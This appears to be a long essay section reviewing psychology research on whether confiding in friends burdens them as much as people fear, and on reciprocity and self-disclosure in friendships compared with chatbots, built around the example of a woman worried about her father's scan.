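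The teenagers in the study by Ramirez and colleagues also gave different reasons in answer to different questions. They said the main obstacles to getting help for self-injury were stigma and the fear that an adult would have to report it. They mentioned not wanting to bother people when they explained what they liked about AI. Nine were in therapy, and three of those had not told their therapist that they injured themselves. A teenager might therefore take everyday complaints to a chatbot to spare their friends, but keep self-injury from a therapist because of what the therapist would do.

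Varadarajan and colleagues asked why people use AI, which is not necessarily why they avoid confiding in a particular person. Someone might use a chatbot partly to avoid burdening a sister and still tell her everything at the weekend. To learn why people keep quiet, researchers would have to ask them about a specific problem and a specific person they didn't tell.

People may also say they didn't want to worry a friend because it sounds considerate, whereas saying they were afraid the friend would think less of them would admit insecurity and imply that the friend is judgmental. One 21-year-old in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues seems to have noticed doing this, and thought they had "pushed people away with the excuse of not wanting to burden them".

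It is unclear how common such excuses are. More than half of the survey's participants admitted to worrying about judgment or misunderstanding, which is some evidence that they weren't simply trying to look good. A person could be candid about that worry and still exaggerate their concern for others, but it would be odd to believe participants about one reason and not the other.

Other people may not know why they started. Most participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues first used chatbots for practical tasks and later drifted into personal conversations. One did not remember how this began and noticed it only when a conversation upset them.

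### Comparing the two reasons directly

Experiments in which people choose between AI and a human could show whether worry about burdening the listener or worry about being judged matters more, but only if they measure both. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran three studies in which 1,951 participants chose whether to tell an AI or another person about a recent emotional experience. They rated each option on emotional support, judgment, advice and confidentiality, but none of the 14 statements they rated was about tiring or upsetting the listener. Expected support and freedom from judgment best predicted the choice, but the studies couldn't show whether worry about burdening the listener would have predicted it as well or better.

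The human in those experiments was also a stranger taking part in the same study for pay. People could still feel embarrassed in front of a stranger, but few would worry much about burdening someone who had signed up for the task and whom they would never meet again. The experiments were therefore more likely to detect fear of judgment than worry about being a burden, and the result might be different if the human were a close friend. Shi and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to friends.

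Evidence from teenagers and from outside the United States has similar limits. The adolescents Ramirez and colleagues interviewed all injured themselves, which carries more stigma than most of what teenagers confide. They gave several motives, but we can't use their interviews to rank those motives for teenagers in general. Chen and Hiniker included people from outside the United States and held some interviews in other languages, but everyone they interviewed had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research on Chinese young adults as evidence that people like confiding without social obligations. Those obligations could be protecting the listener, keeping up appearances or returning the favour, so the finding doesn't show whether burden or judgment matters more.

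The evidence so far supports a weaker version of the first premise. Many people who confide in AI want to avoid burdening someone, but many are also protecting themselves, and removing one worry may not remove the other. If the woman with the scan held back only to spare her friends, learning that they would be glad to listen might be enough to make her call.

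## Whether friends mind as much as people expect

The woman who told ChatGPT about her father's scan had to guess how her friends would feel if she called. The first premise of the argument is that confiding in friends burdens them as much as people expect. Psychologists have compared guesses like hers with what helpers and listeners report, and found that people usually overestimate how much others mind. But most of those comparisons involved small favours or short conversations, and researchers have found that months of exposure to someone's distress can wear people down.

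A friend can also be burdened without minding it. The woman may be right that her friend would lose some sleep over the news, but wrong to assume her friend would rather not hear it.

### How prediction studies work

In a prediction study, one person predicts how another will feel about helping or listening, and the other person reports how it felt. Both answer on the same scale, and the difference between their answers is the error. If a caller expects to inconvenience a friend by 6 points out of 10 and the friend reports 2, the caller has overestimated by 4 points.

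In the simplest studies, researchers ask half of the participants to imagine asking for help and the other half to imagine being asked. The second group may overestimate how gladly they would agree. Live studies avoid this problem because one participant makes a real request to another. Helpers might still give a polite answer instead of an honest one, so it matters that they can answer privately and anonymously.

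The published error is usually an average. A group can overestimate inconvenience by 2 points on average even if some members guess correctly and a few guess too low.

### Small favours

In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley (2022) ran six experiments on asking for help, with 2,118 participants in the United States. In one, visitors to a public botanical garden could have a free instant photo if they asked a stranger to take it. Before asking, visitors predicted how willing the stranger would be, giving an average of 7.45 out of 10, while the strangers reported 8.87. The experimenters noticed that visitors often sounded apologetic, while the strangers usually agreed at once and smiled.

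A second experiment in the garden compared 50 pairs of strangers with 50 pairs who had come together, mostly couples and friends. Visitors predicted their companions' feelings more accurately than strangers' feelings, but still slightly underestimated how willing their companions would be (8.68 predicted, 9.29 actual). Strangers were almost as willing as companions.

Zhao and Epley also measured how inconvenienced and annoyed helpers felt, on a combined scale from 0 to 10:

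| Request | Inconvenience the asker expected | Inconvenience the helper reported |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined everyday favours from a stranger | 4.50 | 3.23 |
| Remembered requests, mostly between friends or relatives | 2.92 | 2.33 |
| Photo taken by a stranger (first garden experiment) | 3.21 | 0.51 |
| Photo taken by a stranger (second garden experiment) | 3.28 | 0.71 |
| Photo taken by a friend, partner or relative | 2.36 | 0.63 |
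| Help with a letter-counting task in a laboratory | 4.42 | 1.40 |

The remembered requests come closest to ordinary life. Ninety-nine people described a time they had asked for help, and 99 others described a time someone had asked them. The gap between expected and reported inconvenience was smallest here and fell just short of statistical significance. Askers expected about as much inconvenience as the visitors with the camera did, but helpers reported at least three times as much as the people who took a photo. Actual inconvenience may get closer to what askers expect as favours become more demanding. This comparison is only suggestive, because askers and helpers were remembering different events.

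People who asked for help still overestimated the inconvenience after receiving it, though by less than before. In the laboratory task, one participant had too many pages to finish and asked the other to take one. After receiving the help, askers lowered their estimate of the inconvenience from 4.42 to 2.96, which was still about twice what the helpers reported.

Askers also misjudged why people help. In the first garden experiment, 74% of askers thought the stranger would agree at least partly because of social pressure, but only 2% of the strangers gave pressure as a motive. This matters for people who worry about burdening their friends, because a friend who agrees reluctantly is burdened in a way the asker can't see.

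Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If you need help, just ask*, found that people underestimated by as much as half how likely others were to agree to a request. They argued that askers think about the trouble of helping and overlook how awkward it is to refuse. If so, hidden burdens would be more common, since a friend who answers the phone might have preferred not to. Zhao and Epley found little support for this explanation. In the first garden experiment, askers overestimated how uncomfortable the stranger would be about refusing.

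However, Zhao and Epley acknowledge that they tested fairly simple requests, such as taking a photo. They expect people to feel more pressure when a request is difficult or unpleasant. Newark, Bohns and Flynn (2016), in *A Helping Hand is Hard at Work*, found that people also underestimate how much effort helpers put in. That extra effort may mean a friend is more willing to help than expected, but it will also leave her more tired.

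### Personal conversations

Hearing about a friend's sick parent resembles an intimate conversation. In *Overly Shallow?*, Kardas, Kumar and Epley (2022) studied how well people predict how such conversations will go, mostly between strangers. In one experiment, 25 pairs of financial executives spent about ten minutes discussing four personal questions, including one about a time they had cried in front of someone. Their partners were much more interested in their answers than they had expected. They also found the conversation less awkward than they had predicted and felt closer to their partner.

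Listeners may want to hear more than tellers want to reveal. In a pilot study, 188 people imagined meeting a stranger and chose five questions for the conversation. Those who would only listen chose more intimate questions than those who would have to answer. But people who are curious about a stranger for a few minutes may not be willing to share a friend's fear for weeks.

In another experiment, Kardas and colleagues recruited 100 pairs of strangers and 100 pairs of friends, partners or relatives in a park, and had half of each group discuss deeper questions than usual. Strangers greatly underestimated how much their partner would care about their answers. People who knew each other also underestimated this, but by so little that the difference was barely statistically significant. They more clearly overestimated how awkward the conversation would be, though again by less than strangers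 did.

The woman with the scan probably knows that her friends care about her and fears that the news will upset them because they do. Learning that people care more than expected would help someone who was afraid of boring a friend, but it could make this woman more worried, because a friend who cares more will presumably be more upset.

The conversation studies don't show how upset a listener becomes. Participants rated awkwardness, enjoyment and happiness right after talking, and nobody asked them whether they were still worrying that night. They also took turns talking, so neither person only listened. Personal conversations may have a downside. In an experiment with 178 master's students, those who had discussed personal questions felt lonelier afterwards than those who had discussed haircuts and television. Kardas and colleagues suspect that questions about crying and embarrassment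 had brought back bad memories. They did not measure loneliness again in the later experiments.

These studies concern indifference and awkwardness more than judgment. The same team found in *Let It Go* that people also overestimate how much revealing a damaging secret will hurt their reputation, but that finding concerns fear of judgment rather than worry about burdening friends.

### Friends who hold back

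The woman might think her friends are silent because they have no energy for her. But a friend who suspects something is wrong may be holding back because of a similar mistake. Dungan, Munguia Gomez and Epley studied people who were considering offering support in *Too Reluctant to Reach Out* (2022). In their first study, 100 people each thought of five others who were going through a difficult time. The better they expected a supportive message to be received, the more they wanted to send one.

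In the second study, 120 students wrote to someone they knew at their university. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Can I Help?* reports that recipients found the messages warmer and less awkward than the senders had expected, however close the sender felt to them. Only 50 recipients answered the survey, though, and those who welcomed the message may have been more likely to do so.

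In the third study, 50 pairs of strangers met in person, and one person in each pair read about a difficulty the other was facing and then tried to be supportive. Again the recipients responded more positively than the supporters had predicted. A survey of 300 people suggested a reason. Those who imagined giving support thought first about whether they would do it competently, while those who imagined receiving it thought first about its warmth. *Undersociality*, a review of this research by Epley, Kardas and colleagues, lists this difference in focus as one of three reasons people misjudge how others will respond to them.

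None of these studies measured whether supporters minded giving support. They show that people welcome an offer of support more than the person making it expects, but not whether friends welcome a request for it, so they bear only indirectly on the worry about being a burden. If the friend with the newborn hasn't asked the woman how things are, she may be afraid of saying the wrong thing, and her silence doesn't prove that she would rather not know.

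### Replications and other countries

Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote all three main papers, so it matters whether other teams find the same. Direct replications by independent researchers are hard to find, but one team has replicated a closely related result. Liu, Rim and colleagues (2022), in *The surprise of reaching out*, found that people underestimate how much others appreciate hearing from them. Clearer Thinking's *Reaching out is more appreciated than you probably think* (2023) describes a repeat of one of their experiments with 742 people, up from 201. Some participants imagined contacting an acquaintance they hadn't spoken to recently, and others imagined that the acquaintance contacted them. As in the original, those who imagined being contacted expected to appreciate it more than those who imagined reaching out had predicted.

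Both groups only imagined the contact, and nobody had bad news to share. Clearer Thinking also points out that participants may have picked acquaintances they especially wanted to hear from. That would have produced a gap even if people in general predict each other's reactions well.

Research outside the United States suggests that the size and even direction of the error can vary. In *Social prediction errors in assisting strangers* (2025), 240 Chinese students imagined either helping a stranger or receiving help. Helpers mostly underestimated how grateful and satisfied the other person would be. But when the helper had damaged the other person's phone while taking a photo, the error disappeared. In another scenario where the help failed, helpers overestimated how enthusiastic they would seem.

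People in different countries may also disagree about what counts as a burden. In *Social Support in Two Cultures*, Japanese participants rated everyday acts of support as more burdensome for the giver than European American participants did. Yet the situations collected in Japan did not seem more burdensome than those collected in the United States. A Japanese and an American listener might therefore experience the same call differently, and the American prediction studies can't show how accurately people in Japan predict such feelings.

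### What listeners report about distress

In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, the Australians who mentioned harm to the people they told were giving their own impression. They may have misread their listeners, as the visitors with the camera did, so evidence from the listeners themselves is better.

For *Depression and the Response of Others* (1976), the psychologist James Coyne had 45 female students each talk on the phone for 20 minutes with a stranger. Some of the strangers were depressed outpatients, some were outpatients who were not depressed, and the rest were not patients. Students who had talked to a depressed patient felt more depressed, anxious and hostile afterwards than the other students did. They were also less willing to have further contact with the person.

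So a single conversation can be hard on a listener. This finding is difficult to apply to the woman with the scan, who is frightened but not clinically depressed, and whose listener would be an old friend. The students had no shared history that might have made them patient. But they could hang up after 20 minutes and never speak to the person again, which a friend can't do.

Coyne also suggested how depression strains relationships over time. A depressed person asks whether others really care, and they say they do. The person doubts they mean it and asks again. The others become irritated but try to hide it, and their replies sound less sincere, which gives the person more reason to ask.

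Later researchers called this excessive reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking for reassurance from people who have already given it. Starr and Davila (2008), in *Excessive Reassurance Seeking, Depression, and Interpersonal Rejection*, pooled the studies on it and found that people who sought more reassurance were more likely to be depressed, with a correlation of 0.32, and slightly more likely to be rejected by others, with a correlation of 0.14. The second correlation is weak, so most of the differences in rejection must have other causes. People may also ask for more reassurance because they are already losing a friend's affection.

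Friends can make each other feel worse even when neither rejects the other. Co-rumination means repeatedly discussing problems together, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. In *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment*, Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed 813 children and adolescents for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more went on to have closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among boys, co-rumination predicted closer friendships but not more symptoms. A girl could truthfully say that she values these talks even though they are making her feel worse, so asking only whether she minds them would miss the harm.

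Listeners may also have to keep what they hear to themselves. Slepian and Greenaway asked people about secrets that others had confided in them for *The Benefits and Burdens of Keeping Others' Secrets* (2018). People felt more burdened by a secret when their thoughts kept returning to it, but being trusted with it also made them feel closer to the person who told them. If the woman asks one friend not to tell the other about the scan, she adds to that friend's burden, especially if the two friends see each other often.

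The burden is clearest among people who live with someone who is ill. Coyne, Kessler and colleagues (1987), in *Living With a Depressed Person*, surveyed adults who lived with a depressed patient. When the patient was in a depressive episode, more than 40% of these adults were distressed enough to meet a standard threshold for referral to psychological help. Schulz and Beach (1999), in *Caregiving as a Risk Factor for Mortality*, followed more than 800 older people who lived with a spouse. Over four years, those who found caring for a disabled spouse a strain were 63% more likely to die than those whose spouse was not disabled. Those who provided care without strain had no clear increase in risk.

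These findings show how serious the strain of caring can be, but carers do much more than listen. They may lift, wash and feed someone, lose income and give up their own friendships. A friend who takes a phone call does none of this, so mortality among carers is not a good reason to avoid calling her.

### One call and forty-two calls

The two bodies of research differ mainly in what the helper was asked to do. Suppose the woman messages the friend with the newborn to ask if she is free to talk. The friend answers on Saturday afternoon, when she has had some sleep and her mother has the baby. They talk for half an hour, and the friend is sad about the news and thinks about it that evening. If the woman expected her friend to rate how much she minded as 6 out of 10, and the friend would say 2, the woman has overestimated the burden in the way that Zhao and Epley found.

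Now suppose the family has to wait six weeks for a diagnosis, and the woman calls at eleven every night. Over 42 calls, her friend, who already sleeps too little, loses 21 hours of sleep. There is no news after the first call, so they go over the same possibilities. Each time, the woman asks whether her father will be all right, and her friend says something comforting that she can't know to be true. The friend has promised to tell nobody, and she keeps answering the phone because it would feel cruel not to.

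By the fifth week the friend might rate the burden at 8. If the woman still guesses 6, she is now underestimating it by 2 points. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same guess can be too high for one call and too low for repeated calls. Evidence that people overestimate the burden of the first call therefore may not apply to the fortieth.

Whether a friend minds may depend on how often she is called as well as how tired she is. A tired friend might welcome one short call, but even a well-rested one might tire of nightly calls. It also helps if the friend can say no, which is easier with a message she can answer the next day than with a ringing phone. Splitting the calls between two friends would halve the load on each.

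### When the worry is mistaken and when it is sound

Someone who has never told a friend about a problem and expects the friend to be annoyed is probably too pessimistic. This is clearest for modest requests that the friend could easily turn down. Zhao and Epley point out that the mistake is likely to last, because people who never ask don't find out they were wrong.

The worry about burdening a friend is more credible when it rests on something the friend has said or done, such as giving shorter replies or saying that she can't talk about illness this month. A person who has confided in the same friend many times also has better evidence than someone guessing about a stranger. The teenagers with chronic pain in *If It Ever Really Hurts, I Try Not to Let Them Know* feared that support would fade over time, and Coyne's theory gives some reason to take that fear seriously.

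If the woman is worried that her news will upset her friends, she is probably right. But the prediction studies give no evidence that friends generally want to be protected from such news. Whether she should tell them depends on what they would prefer, and she could find out by asking whether they feel able to hear something difficult.

Much less is known about people in serious distress. The prediction studies recruited park visitors, students and online volunteers. In *People systematically underestimate how positively recipients will respond to social support*, Manis (2022) notes that future research could test people in significant distress. Depression might increase the usual error by making someone more pessimistic about how friends will react. It might also make the conversations harder on friends, as Coyne's experiment suggests, in which case the pessimism would be partly accurate.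 Both could be true of the same person. This uncertainty applies to many of the people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, all of whom had recently had serious mental health difficulties.

The prediction studies did not test suicidal crises. A friend who learns that someone is thinking about suicide will almost certainly be distressed, which is much worse than the mild inconvenience that the people with the camera reported. That distress isn't a reason to keep quiet, because the friend would suffer far more if the person died.

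The studies also did not cover unsafe homes. Someone who lives with a violent partner or parent may have good reason to hide a pregnancy, a debt or a plan to leave, because the listener might hurt them. Findings about helpful strangers in a garden are not a reason to confide in that partner or parent.

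## What a listener is owed in return

The woman with the worrying scan might hesitate to call her friends even if she knew they would be glad to hear from her. A friend who spends an evening comforting her has done her a favour that she may not know how to return. Psychologists use the word "reciprocity" both for this give and take and for the tendency of one personal confession to bring out another. She owes a chatbot no favour in return, but she may also hear no confession in reply to hers, and people often become close by exchanging confessions.

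### Feeling in debt

The norm of reciprocity is the social rule that people should return the benefits they receive. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, in *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), reduced it to the demands that people help, and not injure, those who have helped them. He suspected that every society has some version of the rule, but thought it could not fully apply to those unable to repay, such as children and some old or disabled people.

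Indebtedness is the uncomfortable sense of owing something to a person who has helped. In *A Theory of Indebtedness* (1980), the psychologist Martin Greenberg proposed that its strength depends on two things:

I = x₁B + x₂C

Here I is the indebtedness, B is how much the recipient benefited, and C is how much the helper gave up to help. The weights x₁ and x₂ are how much B and C matter, and Greenberg expected B to matter more.

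If he is right, learning that a friend doesn't mind listening reduces the feeling of debt without removing it. Suppose the woman expects a call to benefit her by 8 and burden her friend by 6, and the benefit counts twice as much as the burden. Her indebtedness is then 2 × 8 + 6 = 22. If she learns that the call would burden her friend by only 2, her indebtedness falls to 18. The numbers are invented, but they show why correcting someone's overestimate of the burden might not be enough to make them call.

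Feeling indebted to a friend is different from worrying about burdening them, although both can make a person say "I don't want to impose". One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would confide in the friend if they were certain they could return the favour. That certainty would reassure someone who hates owing people, but it would do little for someone who expects the news to keep the friend awake, because returning the favour wouldn't prevent the lost sleep.

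Greenberg and Shapiro (1971), in *Indebtedness*, found that people were less willing to ask for help when they expected to be unable to return it. This puts people with a long illness or lasting depression at a disadvantage, because they may need help often and have little energy to give it.

### Friends who keep no accounts

Close friends don't usually expect repayment. The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished two kinds of relationship in *Interpersonal Attraction in Exchange and Communal Relationships* (1979). In an exchange relationship, such as one between business acquaintances, people give a benefit because they have received one or expect one in return. In a communal relationship, such as one between relatives or close friends, they give one because the other person needs it.

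In one experiment, unmarried male students helped a woman with a task, and she either repaid them or only thanked them. Some of the men believed she was new to the university and keen to meet people, while others believed she was married and her husband was coming to collect her. Repayment made the men like her more if she seemed unavailable, but less if she seemed to be looking for friends.

Clark later tested whether people keep track of who has done what. In *Record Keeping in Two Types of Relationships* (1984), pairs searched for numbers in a grid to earn a joint reward. Participants could use the same colour of pen as their partner or a different colour, which would show how much each had contributed. Strangers tended to choose a different colour, while friends did not.

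A friend might therefore be hurt if the woman sent an expensive present the morning after a call, because it would look like an attempt to settle a bill. But the participants in the 1979 experiment were strangers who might have become friends, and people who have known each other for years may be more forgiving about presents.

The participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues who expected to have to be useful in return for emotional support seems to have seen all their relationships as exchange relationships. The people around them may really have kept track of what they were owed, or they may have been friends who expected nothing. The published answer is too short to tell which.

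A friend who expects nothing in return can still leave someone feeling indebted. In Greenberg's formula, the feeling depends on how much the help was worth and how much the friend seemed to give up to provide it, not on what the friend expects. A generous friend may give help that is worth a great deal, so telling the woman that she owes nothing might not change how she feels.

Communal relationships also have unwritten obligations. Each person should respond when the other is in need. If the father's illness lasts a year, the woman may forget to ask about the divorce or the baby, and feel that she is failing her friends even though none of them is keeping track of who has helped whom.

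Being unable to give anything can be painful in itself, and in the interpersonal theory of suicide, it is a sign of thwarted belongingness. A friend who wants the woman to feel free to call may do better to ask her for something than to insist that she owes nothing. If the woman minded the newborn for an afternoon while the mother slept, it would help them both and might make the next call easier.

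### One confidence invites another

Disclosure reciprocity is the tendency to answer a personal revelation with one of similar intimacy. In *Social Penetration* (1973), the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor made it central to their theory of how people become close. Acquaintances begin with safe subjects such as work and hobbies. If each responds to the other's openness by revealing a little more, they gradually come to share fears and private feelings.

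Confiding something in return doesn't settle a debt the way repaying a favour does. Suppose a woman phones a friend about a medical scan, and the friend admits that she has barely slept since her husband moved out. The woman now has a second thing to worry about. Yet both may end the call feeling closer, and the friend may have been waiting for a chance to say it.

Experiments with strangers support the idea that such exchanges bring people together. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *Taking turns*, found that strangers liked each other more after a first conversation if their self-disclosure was reciprocal. *The benefits of turn‐taking reciprocal self‐disclosure in get‐acquainted interactions* later compared pairs who took turns disclosing throughout two conversations with pairs in which one person disclosed while the other listened, then swapped roles for the second conversation.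 Pairs who took turns reported more attraction to each other.

The difference was largest after the first conversation, when one person in each of the other pairs had only listened. By the end of the second, everyone had both disclosed and listened, but hearing a partner's disclosures later does not seem to have fully made up for hearing none in the first conversation.

Friends have longer than strangers to return a confidence. Derlega, Wilson and Chaikin found in *Friendship and Disclosure Reciprocity* (1976) that people matched the intimacy of a personal note from a stranger, but not of one from a friend. A friend can listen tonight and confide next month. The turn-taking experiments are therefore better evidence of how friendships begin than of what the woman's friends would need to tell her on the phone.

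How the listener responds to a confession also matters. In *Intimacy as an interpersonal process*, Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998) had people fill in a diary immediately after each of their social interactions. Feelings of intimacy depended on how much the person and their partner had each disclosed, and on how responsive the partner seemed. A friend who says nothing about her own life can still create closeness by showing that she has understood.

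### Computers that go first

Researchers have tested whether disclosure reciprocity also works with machines by having computers make statements about themselves. These statements are self-disclosure only in a loose sense, since they are scripted or describe an invented life, but people respond to them.

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) reports the best-known early experiment. A computer asked people personal questions, and with some participants it shared information about itself before each one. For example, it said that it rarely reached its potential because most users never needed its full speed, then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People were more likely to reveal intimate information if the computer had shared something first. They were also more likely to do so if the questions started out harmless and gradually became personal, much as Altman and Taylor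 described for human acquaintances.

Moon was studying how companies could get information from consumers. In a second experiment, exchanging intimate information also influenced how people behaved in later interactions. A chatbot that seems to give something back may belong to someone who wants something from the user.

*I Hear You, I Feel You* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect over three weeks with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes the study more fully. The 47 participants were students in Japan, aged 20 to 27, without serious mental health problems. They chatted for seven to ten minutes on most days. The chatbot asked everyone about their mood and their day, and every other day it added two sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them.

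Two of the three groups also made small talk with the chatbot. With one group it gave general answers about itself, and with the other it described feelings and thoughts in detail. Participants knew that the chatbot ran automatically and that its persona was based on a human counsellor's background. When they answered the sensitive questions, it gave only simple replies and revealed nothing about itself in any group.

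Participants rated how intimate they felt with the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the chatbot revealed in small talk | Intimacy after one week | Intimacy after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No small talk | 4.43 | 4.75 |
| General answers | 4.38 | 5.13 |
| Detailed feelings and thoughts | 4.93 | 5.87 |

Only the last group's increase was statistically significant. That group also wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, and the group without small talk wrote the shortest. Both groups that made small talk expressed more feelings in their answers than the group that didn't. The groups differed little at first in how many of their thoughts they revealed, but the differences widened from about the ninth day.

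The group without small talk is a poor comparison because its members missed a pleasant part of the conversation as well as the chatbot's self-disclosure, and some complained that using the chatbot was like filling in a survey. It is fairer to compare the group that got general answers from the chatbot with the group that got detailed ones. Detailed answers led people to write more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much feeling they expressed.

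The interviews reveal more about whether people feel they owe a chatbot anything. One participant had noticed how much detail the chatbot gave about itself and said, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously." This is close to the obligation people feel towards a friend. Another participant in the same group, whose chatbot followed the same script, felt no such obligation and contrasted it with an anonymous stranger online, whose feelings would still matter: "But I don't have to care about the chatbot."

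Moon's computer and Lee's chatbot both worked largely from prepared questions and statements, and several of the students were disappointed that the chatbot didn't respond to what they had told it. A current assistant would respond at length, so it might seem attentive without claiming to have a life of its own, a possibility these experiments could not test.

More recent work suggests that a chatbot's self-disclosure can still help people open up, at least about everyday stress. Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, built a chatbot that mentions its own worries before asking students about theirs. Students named the causes of their stress more concretely and made more practical plans for coping with this chatbot than with an otherwise identical one that didn't mention any worries.

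But people also confide in machines that reveal nothing. The woman who typed her fear into a chat about meal planning didn't need ChatGPT to disclose anything first. In *Personally speaking*, Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026) studied conversations with a daily planner that had minimal social abilities. A hidden person operated the planner, which was meant to look automated. Users disclosed personal information fairly often and kept doing so over several sessions, so novelty alone can't explain it.

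### Feeling close to an invented student

In the largest of these experiments, people felt closer to an AI than to other humans, but only under certain conditions. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) recruited 492 students in Germany for *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Participants answered a series of questions in writing and, after each answer, read how their partner had answered the same question. Some pairs made small talk, while others discussed deeper subjects, such as their most treasured memory.

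No partner was present. Six students had written the human answers earlier, in a laboratory. For the AI answers, the researchers asked Google's PaLM 2, a language model that was already outdated when the paper appeared, to invent six students and answer as each of them. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more from each picture to the next.

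Among participants who believed their partner was human, closeness in deep conversation averaged 4.48 with the AI and 3.85 with the real students. In small talk, it was higher with the real students, at 4.33 against 3.82, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to its greater self-disclosure, which they measured with a program that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life. The AI answers scored 38.0 and the human answers 32.3. Participants whose partner scored higher tended to feel closer to that partner (a correlation of 0.24) and to disclose slightly more themselves (0.18).

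This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers didn't vary how much the partners disclosed, and with only six AI and six human partners in the deep conversations, the two sets of answers could have differed in many other ways, such as how polished they were. Word counts also don't distinguish a painful admission from a cheerful sentence about "my friends". Participants disclosed more to the AI, but those who disclosed more did not feel significantly closer.

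The human writers also expected someone in the same room to read their answers, so they had reason to be careful about what they admitted. The model's invented students could describe their deepest regrets without risking anything. In a friendship, a confession is valuable partly because the friend took a risk by making it.

Neither kind of partner reacted to anything the participants wrote. Participants received a confession in return for theirs, but no comfort, follow-up questions or sign of being understood. That may be why deep conversation did not bring people closer than small talk overall. The deep-conversation questions come from an exercise called Fast Friends, and Leckfor et al. note that pairs who do it normally feel more connected than pairs who make small talk.

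Other participants believed their partner was an AI, whether or not an AI wrote the answers. They felt less close (3.72, against 4.17 for those who believed they were talking to a human) and wrote about 182 words instead of 198, but they still felt closer at the end than at the start. These results are more relevant to ChatGPT users, who know they are talking to a machine. They suggest that an AI's self-disclosure can create some closeness, but not that it creates more than a human's would.

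### How much a machine can say about itself

People may also reject deep confessions from something that looks like a machine. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, had 193 Korean students go through a short scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. Its picture was either a photograph of a woman or a faceless robotic device. The script covered problems such as academic stress at three levels of self-disclosure. Cure presented the material as plain fact, as a painful experience that someone else had told it about, or as its own painful experience. Students rated how close they felt to it on four questions, with answers from 1 to 7:

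| Cure's self-disclosure | Intimacy with robotic picture | Intimacy with human photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's experience | 4.21 | 3.35 |
| Its own experience | 3.45 | 4.11 |

With the photograph, students felt closest when Cure claimed that it, too, had been hurt. With the robotic picture, that claim removed nearly all the benefit of the milder version, though students didn't find the claim inappropriate. Jang and colleagues suggest that people don't expect machines to feel, so a machine that claims deep feelings seems less human to them.

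The peak in the middle of the robotic column is less certain than it looks because the researchers removed 21 participants from that condition, after an unusual number of responses arrived in a short time and differed from the rest. Students replied by pressing buttons with prepared answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have confided more. Every version of Cure also had some kind of picture, unlike the plain text box many people use to talk to ChatGPT.

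To exchange confidences as a friend would, an assistant would need experiences to confide, and in both experiments it had to invent them. A human face makes these invented experiences more believable, but Jang and colleagues warn that they are still untrue.

### Losing the debt and the exchange

The woman can feel indebted to her friends because they have limited time and troubles of their own that she could help with. Those troubles also give them something to confide in her. ChatGPT has no divorce or newborn to deal with, so it can listen to her without creating a debt, but it also has nothing to confide that would let her comfort it or make her feel trusted.

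Debts can also help a friendship. Gouldner pointed out that people have reason not to cut ties with someone they still owe. If the woman feels she owes her friend an evening, she will probably get in touch again and may hear how the friend is coping. A conversation with ChatGPT gives her no such reason to call anyone.

A chatbot that talks about its own troubles can bring back some of the closeness and, as one of Lee's participants found, some of the obligation. Companion apps that claim to have needs go further. But what the user gives a chatbot in return doesn't benefit a friend.

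Someone who has spent the week looking after other people may want half an hour with a chatbot, when nobody needs anything from them, and may be a better friend afterwards. Mutual confiding between friends is more likely to suffer if one of them confides only in a chatbot, since friends who hear nothing personal have less reason to confide in return. The experiments on chatbot self-disclosure didn't follow anyone's friendships, so they can't show how often this happens. A trial in which students texted either a peer or a chatbot is more relevant to that question.

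A chatbot can also help two people confide in each other. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot guide 36 couples through a discussion of personal questions. For one group, the chatbot only asked the questions. For a second, it also gave encouragement and choices that made it easier to open up. For a third, it did all of this and prompted each partner to respond supportively to the other.

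The chatbot's encouragement was enough to make people disclose more deeply, but partners reliably grew closer only when it also prompted them to support each other. The couples had agreed to talk, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade the woman to call her friend. It does suggest that opening up doesn't by itself bring people closer, and that closeness depends on what the other person gives in return.

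## What it means for a listener to have no needs

Premise 2 of the argument is that confiding in a chatbot places no burden on it and that the chatbot requires nothing in return. People often think of chatbots this way. KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?*, a podcast episode from October 2026, introduces them as available at all hours and says they "never ask anything of you".

A listener without needs doesn't get tired, hurt or worried by what it hears, and wants nothing back. These traits don't always go together. When the woman with the worrying scan decides not to call the friend with the newborn, she may think her friend has little time, is already tired, would find the news upsetting, or has enough troubles of her own. She may also think her friend will remember the call when they see each other again, or will expect her to listen in return some day.

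ChatGPT differs from the friend in nearly all of these ways. Other listeners differ from her in only some of them:

| | Diary | Pet | Stranger on a train | Paid therapist | Friend | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has limited time | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes, but sells it | Yes | No, apart from usage limits |
| Gets tired of listening | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds the news upsetting | No | No, but may react to tears | Yes | Yes, but has training | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
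| Has troubles of its own | No | Yes, but listening doesn't add to them | Yes, but the teller rarely knows them | Yes, but keeps them out of the session | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Will go on seeing the teller | No | Yes | No | Only in sessions | Yes | Only through saved chats and memory |
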